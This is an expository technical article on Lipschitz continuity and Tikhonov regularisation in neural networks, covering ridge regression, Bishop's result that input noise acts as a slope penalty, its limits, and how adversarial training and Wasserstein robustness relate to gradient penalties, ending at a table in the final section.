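# Lipschitz continuity and Tikhonov regularisation as smoothness controls on neural network outputs

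## What are the Lipschitz constant and Tikhonov regularisation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network is smooth when small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output.

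Two older mathematical ideas are used to control this smoothness. The Lipschitz constant, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Tikhonov regularisation, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, is a way of fitting a function by adding a squared penalty to the error being minimised. The penalty can apply to the size of the solution or to its derivatives.

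### Lipschitz constants and the Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The double bars stand for the size of a vector, for now its ordinary Euclidean length. The sine function has Lipschitz constant 1, because its slope never exceeds 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line: it rises by 201 between 100 and 101, by 2,001 between 1,000 and 1,001, and so on without limit. On the interval from −5 to 5 its constant is 10.

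A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, and it may be far above the true value. For example, earlier literature listed a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that many older networks apply to their internal signals. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proved that the exact value is 1/4, so 1 is a valid bound but is four times the exact value.

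The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. For a function with several inputs and outputs it comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁, 2x₁² + 5x₂).

Its Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4x₁, 5). At any input with x₁ = 1, this is the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and a small step δ from that input changes the output by approximately Aδ.

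How far A stretches a step depends on the step's direction. A 2-by-2 matrix turns the circle of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the matrix's singular values. For A they are √45 ≈ 6.71, for steps along (1, 1), and √5 ≈ 2.24, for steps along (1, −1). The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The local Lipschitz constant of f is therefore 6.71 at x₁ = 1, while at x₁ = 0 it is 5. It grows without limit as x₁ moves away from zero, so f has no Lipschitz constant over the whole plane. On the strip where x₁ lies between −1 and 1, f has a Lipschitz constant of 6.71.

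On that strip, the global constant equals the largest local one because the strip is convex. The straight line between any two inputs stays inside it, and the total change along the line is a sum of small changes, each within its local limit. Luo assumes a convex input domain for neural networks too, so the same rule applies to them. Networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks where no derivative exists. Luo uses a generalised gradient at these points, which is the set of slopes on all sides of the kink and everything between them. A purely linear layer has the same Jacobian at every input, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

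The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A that is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √(45 + 5), so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm combines the stretch in all directions, while the spectral norm measures only the largest stretch, which is why average and worst-case slope can differ.

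### The choice of norm

Besides Euclidean length, a change can be measured by the largest change in any single entry or by the sum of the absolute changes. For any pair of such norms, one for inputs and one for outputs, *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) defines the size of a linear map as the size of the largest output that an input of size 1 can produce. The Lipschitz constant of the matrix A therefore depends on the pair of norms.

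| Norm for the input | Norm for the output | Lipschitz constant of A | An input that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 6.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Largest entry | Largest entry | 9 | (1, 1) |
| Sum of entries | Sum of entries | 7 | (1, 0) |
| Largest entry | Sum of entries | 12 | (1, 1) |
| Sum of entries | Largest entry | 5 | (0, 1) |

One matrix yields constants from 5 to 12 depending on the norms, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless the norms are known. The gap widens with more inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If every one of them shifts by 0.01, the change has size 0.01 by its largest entry and about 3.9 by its Euclidean length. Luo follows the common convention of using the Euclidean norm for both inputs and outputs by default.

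### Ill-posed problems

Tikhonov's method comes from the study of inverse problems, which try to recover a cause from its measured effect. For example, a medical scanner records how much X-ray intensity gets through a body from many angles, and a computer must work out the tissue densities inside. Bednarski and Roith give three conditions that make such a problem well-posed: a solution exists for every possible measurement, it is the only one, and it changes continuously with the measurement. A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed. Mathematicians attribute these conditions to Jacques Hadamard, but according to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), his first formulation had only existence and uniqueness, and someone else first stated all three together.

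Failures of stability are the hardest to deal with, and differentiation shows how they arise. Suppose an instrument records a curve and we want its slope. If the recording contains a ripple of height 0.001 that completes 1,000 cycles over the unit interval, the ripple is too small to see on a plot, but it changes the slope by up to 2π × 1,000 × 0.001, or about 6.3, in either direction. Faster ripples of the same height change the slope more, without limit, so the map from curve to slope has no finite Lipschitz constant. Measuring the curve at finitely many points makes the constant finite, but Bednarski and Roith show that it exceeds N − 1 for N grid points, so a finer grid makes the answer more sensitive to noise.

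Tikhonov's first remedy was to restrict the candidate solutions using prior information about what a plausible solution looks like. *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge* dates this idea to 1943 and his regularisation method to 1963. *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) explains that the differentiation problem becomes stable again once the candidates form a compact set, which here means roughly that the set cannot contain ever-faster ripples of a fixed height. The 1963 method replaces the hard restriction with a penalty whose weight the user can adjust. David Phillips developed a similar approach for integral equations in the West, and *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) notes that some of the literature therefore calls the method Tikhonov–Phillips regularisation.

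### Ridge regression

The simplest case is linear regression, where statisticians know Tikhonov's method as ridge regression, a name that Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970. A matrix X holds the data, with one row for each observation and one column for each feature. A vector y holds the measured outcomes, and a vector θ holds the coefficients to be found. Ordinary least squares picks the θ that minimises ‖y − Xθ‖², the squared error. Ridge regression minimises

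‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²,

where the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the solution by setting the gradient of this expression to zero, which gives (XᵀX + λI)θ = Xᵀy and hence

θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every positive λ, even when there are more features than observations and least squares has infinitely many solutions.

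The singular values of X explain what the penalty does. Each singular value s belongs to one combination of coefficients and to one matching pattern in the outcomes. To find its coefficient, least squares divides the amount of that pattern in y by s, so noise along a direction with a tiny s comes out hugely magnified. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares answer by a further factor,

s² / (s² + λ).

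If s² is a hundred times λ, the factor is 0.99 and the answer hardly changes. If s² equals λ, half of the answer remains, and if s² is a hundredth of λ, about 1% remains. Along each direction, the fitted outcomes shrink by the same factor as the answer, as *Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains.

An example with two observations is small enough to check by hand. Let X have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), so that the two features are nearly identical, and let λ be 0.1.

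| Measured outcomes y | Least-squares coefficients | Ridge coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 and 2.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.973 and 0.978 |
| 2.00 and 2.03 | −1 and 3 | 0.978 and 0.984 |

Changing one measurement by 0.02 moves each least-squares coefficient by 2 and changes the sign of one of them, while the ridge coefficients move by less than 0.006. The singular values of X are about 2.005 and 0.005. In the direction of the smaller one, least squares multiplies changes in the outcomes by 1/0.005, or about 200, which is therefore the Lipschitz constant of the map from outcomes to coefficients. Ridge regression multiplies changes in each direction by s/(s² + λ), where s is the singular value for that direction. The larger of the two multipliers is 0.49, and it could not exceed 1/(2√λ), which is 1.58 here, for any matrix X. Bednarski and Roith compare the methods by condition number, the ratio of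 the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix the method inverts. In this example, the penalty reduces the condition number from about 160,000 to 41.

The stability of ridge regression comes with a systematic error, which statisticians call bias. In the first row of the table, the measurements fit the coefficients 1 and 1 perfectly, but ridge regression returns slightly smaller values. If the true coefficients had been −1 and 3, ridge regression would have missed them altogether, because it almost entirely discards the direction in which they differ from 1 and 1. Using the penalty means assuming that the coefficients are small. Bandeira and colleagues make this assumption explicit. If the noise in y follows a bell curve with variance σ², and one believes before seeing the data that each coefficient follows a bell curve around zero with variance τ², then the most probable coefficients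 are exactly the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². In practice nobody knows τ², so people usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit on part of the data, measure the error on the rest, repeat with the parts exchanged, and keep the λ with the lowest average error.

### Penalties on slope and penalties on weights

Nothing obliges the penalty to fall on the size of the solution. Bednarski and Roith allow any quadratic penalty that weights some directions more heavily than others. When the unknown is itself a function f, the usual choice is a weighted sum of squared derivatives. For a function of one variable the method then minimises

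Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σᵣ ∫ wᵣ(x) (f⁽ʳ⁾(x))² dx,

where f⁽ʳ⁾ is the r-th derivative and the weights wᵣ(x), none of them negative, decide how much each derivative counts at each place. The term with r = 0 penalises the function's size, r = 1 its slope and r = 2 its curvature. The choice matters most for rapid oscillation. Compare two waves of equal height on the unit interval, one with a single cycle and one with ten. A penalty on size is the same for both, a penalty on squared slope is 100 times larger for the faster wave, and a penalty on squared curvature is 10,000 times larger.

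For a network with many inputs and outputs, the slope term becomes the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, averaged over inputs. An input-gradient penalty is a penalty on the squared derivatives of a network's output, or of its training loss, with respect to the input. Training on slightly noisy inputs has nearly the same effect.

Weight decay differs from an input-gradient penalty, although its formula looks more like ridge regression. It is a squared penalty on the network's weights, or the equivalent shrinking of the weights at each training step. In a linear model with a single output, the two penalties coincide because the derivative of θ·x with respect to x is θ, so ‖θ‖² is both the squared size of the weights and the squared slope. The two penalties differ in networks with several layers. A chain of ten layers that each multiply their input by 2 has squared weights that sum to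 40 and a slope of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A chain of two layers that multiply by 10 and by 0.1 has squared weights that sum to just over 100 and a slope of 1. Weight decay penalises the first chain less, although it is about a thousand times steeper. The two-layer chain also computes the same function as a pair of layers that each multiply by 1, whose squared weights sum to only 2, and an input-gradient penalty would be the same for both networks.

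### Robustness and generalisation

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change. The change may be accidental, such as fog in front of a camera, or deliberate. Anyone claiming that a model is robust therefore has to specify the kind of change, its largest permitted size and the norm used to measure that size.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In image classification the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and has been proven to still classify correctly under any perturbation up to a stated size.

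The margin of a classifier on one input is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. If a network gives "cat" 4.0, "dog" 2.5 and "fox" 1.0 for a picture of a cat, the margin is 1.5. A negative margin means the network chose the wrong class.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. A model that errs on 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. Bandeira and colleagues caution that the gap properly refers to the average error over the whole population of possible data, which nobody can measure, and that the error on a finite test set only estimates it. Noise in the test set, repeated use of it and a shift in the data can all distort the estimate. Theorists instead try to prove an upper limit on the error or the gap. They call such a bound vacuous when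 it is true but too large to be informative, as with a guarantee that the error rate is below 500%.

Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly, including any noise in the labels. If an annotator labelled a picture of a cat as a dog, an interpolating model classifies that picture as a dog.

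## Why does adding noise to the inputs act as a Tikhonov penalty?

Training with noise means adding a small random vector to each input before passing it to the network, with a fresh vector every time the same example comes round. The target stays the same, so a picture of a cat with faint random speckle keeps the label "cat". Nobody writes a penalty into the training error, but the procedure still favours flatter functions, which makes it a form of implicit regularisation. Where the network is steep around a training input, the noise throws the output far from the target and the squared error rises. Where it is flat, the noise costs almost nothing. (Adding noise when the finished model is in use is a different technique, which serves to prove robustness.)

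In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) calculated how much input noise raises the error. He concluded that small noise acts as a penalty on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its inputs. Most of his argument holds, but one step doesn't prove as much as he claims.

### A linear model

Let the model be y = wx, a line through the origin with slope w, and let t be the target. The noise ξ has mean zero and variance η². The squared error on a noisy input is

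(w(x + ξ) − t)² = (wx − t)² + 2wξ(wx − t) + w²ξ².

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because ξ averages to zero, and turns the last term into η²w². Over n examples the total becomes

Σ (wx − t)² + nη²w²,

which is ridge regression with λ = nη².

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the targets are 2 and 4. Least squares gives a slope of 2. With η² = 0.5, the penalty strength λ is 1, and the slope falls to (1×2 + 2×4)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 10/6, or about 1.67.

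This calculation does not require the noise to be small or to follow a bell curve. The result is the same with several inputs, provided the noise has equal variance in every entry and is uncorrelated between entries. If the model also has an intercept, the noise does not penalise it, because an intercept does not affect the slope. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) therefore describes the linear case as weight decay without the bias parameters, which are the network's intercepts. The equivalence holds for the average over all possible noise, so a model fitted to a finite number of noisy copies will give a result near 10/6 rather than exactly 10/6.

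### Bishop's derivation

For a nonlinear network with a single output y(x), Bishop expands the output in powers of the noise:

y(x + ξ) = y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ + …

Write r = y(x) − t for the residual, the amount by which the network misses the target on the clean input. Subtracting t, squaring, and keeping everything up to second order in the noise gives

r² + 2r Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + (Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ)² + r Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

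The noise again has mean zero, variance η² in every entry and no correlation between entries. Averaging therefore removes the second term and, in the last two, every product of two different entries. The average noisy squared error is approximately

r² + η² [ Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + r Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ² ].

Bishop multiplies the whole error by ½, which does not change the bracket. The left-hand term in the bracket is the squared slope, which is a Tikhonov penalty. The right-hand term is the residual multiplied by the curvature (the sum of the second derivatives). This product can be negative, and Bishop points out that it has no lower bound, so an algorithm that minimised the bracket directly could keep lowering it without ever reaching a minimum.

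His next step removes the curvature term. The targets for one and the same input may vary, for example because annotators disagree, and the function with the smallest average squared error returns their mean at each input. Statisticians call this the conditional mean. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data reaches it when there is no input noise. The noise changes the error by an amount proportional to η², so it moves the best function away from the conditional mean only by an amount of order η². At the new minimum, the residual averaged over the targets is therefore of order η² too. Since the curvature term already carries a factor of η², it contributes only at order η⁴, which is negligible for small noise. That leaves

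average of ½r² + ½η² × average of Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)².

With several outputs, the squared slope is again the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The argument requires only the mean residual at each input to be small, not each residual, so disagreement among labels does not by itself invalidate the argument.

Bishop credited the expansion to Andrew Webb, a British radar researcher. Webb (1991), in *A Comparison of Feed-forward Networks and Maximum Likelihood*, derived both terms and kept both in training. He trained a network on 101 noise-free images to locate a point source from the signals of a row of radar receivers. Adding the two terms, for a noise variance of 0.001, increased the network's bias but reduced its total error on noisy images. A classical maximum-likelihood method still did better. Kiyotoshi Matsuoka claimed in a related 1992 analysis that input noise simply reduces a network's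 sensitivity. According to Bishop, Matsuoka treated the second-order terms inconsistently, and Grandvalet and Canu (1995), in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*, corrected the calculation and its conclusions.

The small-noise expansion is still used. *Learning Spin Hamiltonians from Interacting Magnon Spectra* (2026) applies it to a network that estimates a magnetic material's parameters from its spectrum.

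### A quadratic model

For the model y = ax² one can compute the noisy error in full and compare it with the approximation. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, then ξ⁴ averages to 3η⁴, and the average squared error on an example (x, t) is exactly

(ax² − t)² + η²(6a²x² − 2at) + 3a²η⁴.

The slope of this model is 2ax and its second derivative is 2a. The squared slope is 4a²x², and the residual times the curvature is 2a²x² − 2at. Their sum is 6a²x² − 2at, which matches the bracket in the middle of the formula, so the curvature term has a coefficient of 1. Bishop's formula for the squared error has ½ instead, which would give 5a²x² − at. This looks like a slip, because Webb's formula has 1, and so do Bishop's formula for classification and his later summary. The difference does not affect the step that removes the term, since half of a negligible quantity is also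 negligible. The small-noise expansion omits the last term, 3a²η⁴.

The example also shows how much that step proves. Suppose there is a single data point with x = 1 and t = 1, and η² = 0.01.

| Error being minimised | Best value of a |
|---|---|
| Squared error without noise | 1 |
| Noisy squared error, exact | 0.9526 |
| Slope term and curvature term, coefficient 1 | 0.9528 |
| Slope term and curvature term, coefficient ½ | 0.9571 |
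| Slope term alone | 0.9615 |

Noise moves a by 0.047, while the slope penalty alone moves it by 0.038. The gap comes almost entirely from the curvature term, which is zero at a = 1 but rises as a increases, and so moves the minimum to a smaller a. The η⁴ term accounts for only 0.0002 of the gap. Bishop stated that the same network function minimises the error with and without the curvature term. This is wrong at order η², the lowest order at which noise has any effect. The smallest achievable errors do agree to that order, at 0.0379 for noisy training and 0.0385 for the slope penalty.

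Training with noise and penalising the slope give different results even with unlimited data. Suppose unlimited examples are spread evenly along a line, and their targets follow a sine wave with one cycle per unit of length. Training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 produces a wave 0.952 times the original height. A slope penalty of the same strength produces one 0.910 times the original height, so it flattens the wave roughly twice as much.

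The curvature term drops out in two cases. The first is a linear model, where it is zero everywhere. The second, described in a footnote to Leen's *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, is a network with so many weights that many different settings fit the data optimally. The curvature term is zero at all of these settings, and as the noise shrinks, training selects the one with the smallest average squared slope. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) relies on a version of this case in which the network interpolates its training data and every residual is close to zero. The equivalence is therefore more trustworthy for a network large enough to interpolate than for a small one with a single best fit.

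### Classification

For a yes-or-no classifier, y is a probability between 0 and 1, t is either 0 or 1, and the usual error is the cross-entropy, −t ln y − (1 − t) ln(1 − y). Bishop's expansion now produces three terms. Two of them contain the residual, and he drops them by the same argument, with the same limitation. The remaining penalty is the average of

½η² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² / (y(1 − y)).

The weight in a standard Tikhonov penalty cannot depend on the function being fitted. Here it does, so the penalty is not of the standard form, as Bishop notes. The weight is 4 where the classifier gives both classes equal probability (y = 0.5) and about 101 where y = 0.99.

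This seems to bear down hardest on confident predictions, but the effect reverses if one looks at the score from which the network computes its probability. A network usually passes a score a through the sigmoid to obtain y, and the slope of the sigmoid is y(1 − y). In terms of the score, the penalty becomes

½η² y(1 − y) Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ)²,

with a weight of 0.25 at y = 0.5 and about 0.01 at y = 0.99. Noise therefore restrains the slope of the score mainly near the boundary between the classes and does little where the classifier is already sure.

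### What the result requires

Bishop's argument needs small noise, a large data set and a model flexible enough to reach the conditional mean.

The faster a function varies, the smaller the noise must be for the second-order expansion to be accurate. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave with one cycle per unit by 0.82, and the expansion gives 0.80. For a wave with ten cycles per unit, the correct factor is practically zero, but the expansion gives about −19. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) examines more generally when the expansion is reliable. It uses the mathematics of heat flow, because averaging over Gaussian noise smooths a function in the same way that heat spreading along a metal bar evens out its temperature. The expansion's accuracy depends on how smooth the network is overall, so it can't be judged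 from the network's slope and curvature at the training points alone.

The exact solution shows why plentiful data is needed. Webb showed that, if the model can take any shape, the best function under noise is a weighted average of the training targets. Each target's weight depends on how likely the noise is to carry its input to the point in question. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, studied the same connection with kernel regression, the statistical name for such averages. Suppose there are only two examples, with inputs 0 and 1 and targets 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best function stays below 0.0001 until x = 0.4, climbs to above 0.9999 by x = 0.6, and has a slope of 25 in the middle. A straight line through the two points has a slope of 1. Training with noise has made the function almost flat at both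 examples by concentrating the rise between them. Webb warned that this average is a poor approximation between the samples when the noise is small compared with their spacing, and therefore recommended a model with a restricted form, such as a network, in that case.

Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, raised the same concern about penalties on the Jacobian, which guarantee flatness only for infinitesimal steps away from the training examples. In practice, the architecture and the training algorithm rule out many of the functions that are flat at the training examples but change sharply nearby, but Bishop's theorem does not account for this.

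If the network is not flexible enough, the residuals do not average to zero and the curvature term remains. Fitting y = ax² to the two points of the linear example, (1, 2) and (2, 4), gives a = 1.06 without noise, and the residuals average −0.35. The bracket then contains 11.2 from the squared slope and −0.75 from the curvature. The curvature term is small here, but its negative sign is a problem, because additional upward curvature reduces the error where the network's output is too low on average. Rifai and colleagues warned that this could push a network towards very high curvature and a poor solution.

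Their own experiments suggest that the problem need not be severe. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, a plain network misclassified 1.82%. Input noise reduced this to 1.33% and a direct penalty on the Jacobian to 1.31%, a difference of two images. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, both methods reached 4.85%, compared with 5.74% for the plain network. If the two methods are equivalent, their error rates should be about equal, although two quite different functions can also make the same number of mistakes. Combining the penalty with noise lowered the rates further, to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS. In that combination, Rifai and colleagues added noise only to the inputs at which they evaluated the Jacobian, which penalises squared curvature without producing the residual term.

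### Noise of any size

One family of networks allows an exact calculation for noise of any size. Reed, Marks and Oh, in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, considered a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. In place of the sigmoid, its hidden units use the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which has a very similar shape. Averaging such a unit over Gaussian input noise gives another unit of the same kind, with its weights and its threshold divided by

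√(1 + η²‖w‖²),

where w is the unit's weight vector. Small weights hardly change. Large ones shrink until the unit's steepness is limited by the noise, however large the original weights were. In a test with two inputs and three hidden units, the formula took a few seconds on a personal computer of 1992. Averaging 2,000 noisy samples at every grid point took about 20 hours, and the two results differed by 0.0145 on a root-mean-square basis.

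This formula gives the average output, which determines only part of the training error. For any network and any noise, the average squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output under the noise. Bishop's terms come from these two parts. For small noise, the variance is η² times the squared slope. The average output differs from the clean output by ½η² times the curvature, so squaring the average output's distance from the target produces the product of residual and curvature. Noisy training therefore fits a blurred version of the network to the data and also penalises fluctuations in the output.

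### Noise inside the network

Noise can also be added to the targets, the weights or the weight updates, and *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) compares these with input noise. Weak noise in the targets adds only a constant to the error, so it cannot change which network is best. Noise in the weights favours networks whose output varies smoothly with the weights. In An's simulations, input noise improved performance on new data in both a regression and a classification problem, weight noise improved it only in the classification problem, and noise in the targets or weight updates had practically no effect. The paper also describes the penalties from input noise as related to the usual regularisers but distinct from them, which fits the discrepancy in the quadratic example.

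The difference between input noise and weight noise is clearest in two-layer linear networks, for which *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calculates the expected error under both. The earlier chain that multiplies its input by 10 and then by 0.1 computes the same function as the chain that multiplies by 1 twice, so input noise adds the same amount to the error of each. Adding independent noise of small variance s² to every weight instead raises the expected squared error for an input of 1 by about 100s² in the first chain and 2s² in the second.

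For noise in the hidden layers, Nait-Charif and Ito, in *Improving the performance of feedforward neural networks by noise injection*, proposed adding it at the point where each hidden neuron sums its inputs. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, analysed a network with Gaussian noise in the input and every hidden layer. With squared error, the main effect is the penalty

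½ Σₖ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²,

averaged over the data. Here σₖ² is the noise variance in layer k, Jₖ is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the signals in that layer, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The input counts as layer 0, so the term with k = 0 is Bishop's penalty. For classification, the squared derivatives of each class score carry the weight p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class, which matches the weight on the score in Bishop's cross-entropy case.

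Noise from each layer passes through all the later ones, so the slope of the third layer enters three of these Jacobians and the slope of the sixth enters six. The penalty is therefore strongest on the layers near the output. Camuto and colleagues found that in six-layer ReLU networks trained with noise, the size of the active weights decreased with each layer towards the output. They did not find this pattern in networks trained without noise.

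They also measured everything that this penalty leaves out, including the product of residual and curvature. Across 250 random starting points and noise variances from 0.1 to 4, the penalty was always larger than this remainder, and it stayed larger during the first 100 training steps. The remainder could still be nearly as large as the penalty, so this result does not show that it is negligible. Better evidence is that, on photographs of house numbers, networks trained with the penalty instead of noise of variance 0.1 had similar test errors throughout training to networks trained with the noise.

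The penalty changes if the size of the noise depends on the signal. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and a linear output. Gaussian noise of constant variance in the hidden layer adds the squared output weights to the error, which is ordinary weight decay. With Poisson-like noise, whose variance grows in proportion to a neuron's activity, the output weights of more active neurons are penalised more heavily. Only the Poisson-like noise encouraged the network to divide into separate modules.

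### From noise to other transformations

Leen extended the derivation from random noise to any smooth family of distortions, such as small rotations or shifts of an image. Suppose that a number α controls the distortion, that α = 0 leaves the input unchanged, and that α varies randomly around zero with a small variance σ². Training on distorted examples with their original targets then adds the penalty

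σ² × average of (v · ∇y)²,

where v is the direction in which the input begins to move as α increases and ∇y is the vector of derivatives of the output. A second term, containing the residual, drops out under the same conditions as before. Ordinary noise is the special case in which the distortion shifts every entry of the input independently, so that the penalty covers all directions equally.

For a rotation in the plane, v at the point (x₁, x₂) is (−x₂, x₁), which is at right angles to the line from the origin. A function that depends only on the distance from the origin therefore incurs no penalty, however steeply it rises outwards. Training on rotated examples discourages the network's output from changing under rotation but does not limit its slope in other directions.

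This penalty has the same form as the one in tangent prop, which Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced in 1992 to make networks insensitive to chosen transformations. Its strength is otherwise a free choice, but in Leen's result it equals the variance of the distortions. The correspondence is therefore limited, because raising the variance to strengthen the penalty eventually makes the neglected terms of order σ⁴ important. Leen added that he had compared only the best weights under the two methods, and that training might approach them along quite different paths.

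The same reasoning applies to noise shaped to fit the data. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and mathematicians often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. *Staying on the Manifold* proposes noise that accounts for the surface's geometry. By Leen's formula, small noise that moves an input only along the surface penalises the network's slope along it, but not in directions that point off it.

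## How does penalising average slope differ from bounding the steepest slope?

Training with small input noise penalises the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input, averaged over the data, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits the steepest slope anywhere in the input domain.

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways to summarise the slope of a function with one output, where the slope at an input is the length of the gradient. The mean slope is called total variation, a term from image processing. The mean squared slope is the Tikhonov penalty. The largest slope is the Lipschitz constant on a convex domain. This holds even if the function has kinks, because by Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz function has a derivative at almost every input.

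If a function has slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 5 at four equally likely inputs, its mean slope is 2, its mean squared slope is 7 (with a square root of 2.65), and its largest slope is 5. The mean never exceeds the root mean square, which never exceeds the maximum. The three measures also respond differently when a slope is reduced. Lowering the 5 to 4 reduces the sum of squares by 9, and the sum of the slopes and the maximum by 1 each. Lowering a 1 to 0 also reduces the sum of the slopes by 1, but it reduces the sum of squares by only 1 and leaves the maximum unchanged.

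### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to make its loss, the training error on one example, as large as possible. To first order, this penalises the mean unsquared slope of the loss.

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x, and let the attacker add a vector δ of size at most ε. For small ε,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x) · δ.

The attacker chooses the δ that makes the last term largest. If ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best choice points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖. If ε limits the largest entry, the best choice moves every entry by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the increase is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. For a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the increases are 0.5 and 0.7. Mathematicians call the norm that appears on the gradient the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Averaging over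 the training examples gives

mean of ℓ(x) + ε × mean of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

with the dual norm in the second term. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this result for training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, which halves the penalty.

Bishop's penalty contains a square because the first-order effect of random noise averages to zero. An attacker always chooses a step that increases the loss, so the first-order effect does not cancel. A random step typically changes the loss by 1/√d as much as an attacker's step of the same length, where d is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the attacker's step changes the loss about 388 times as much as a typical random step.

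Adversarial training also penalises the slope of the loss, whereas Bishop's penalty for squared error applies to the slope of the output. For a linear model with residual r and gradient θ, the worst squared error under a Euclidean attack is exactly

(|r| + ε‖θ‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖².

The middle term is the first-order penalty, and it vanishes where the model fits exactly. In the earlier example of y = wx with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the best slope from 2 to 1.82. Attacks of size up to 0.5 leave it at 2, because any departure from the exact fit creates residuals that the attacker can enlarge. For a yes-or-no classifier with cross-entropy loss, the penalty multiplies the slope of the score by the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class, so it is small for confident correct predictions.

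Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks of the same design, some with a gradient penalty and others on attacked images. When the penalty and attacks had matching strengths, the two groups had almost the same average gradients, accuracy and vulnerability to attacks that changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range. Training on attacks refined over seven steps gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The first-order term therefore seems to dominate for attacks this small, but larger attacks would be a harder test of the approximation.

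### One family of penalties

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, obtain all three measures from a single problem. An opponent may move the training data before the model's loss is measured, as long as the Wasserstein distance between the original and moved data is at most α. This distance measures how far one set of data has to move to turn into another. It has a version for each p from 1 to infinity, and p determines how the opponent may divide the movement among the data points.

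Suppose the loss has slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 5 at four data points, and α is 0.1.

| What α limits | Value of p | Penalty, to first order | Increase in mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of each point | ∞ | α × mean slope | 0.20 |
| Root mean square movement | 2 | α × root mean square slope | 0.26 |
| Mean movement | 1 | α × largest slope | 0.50 |

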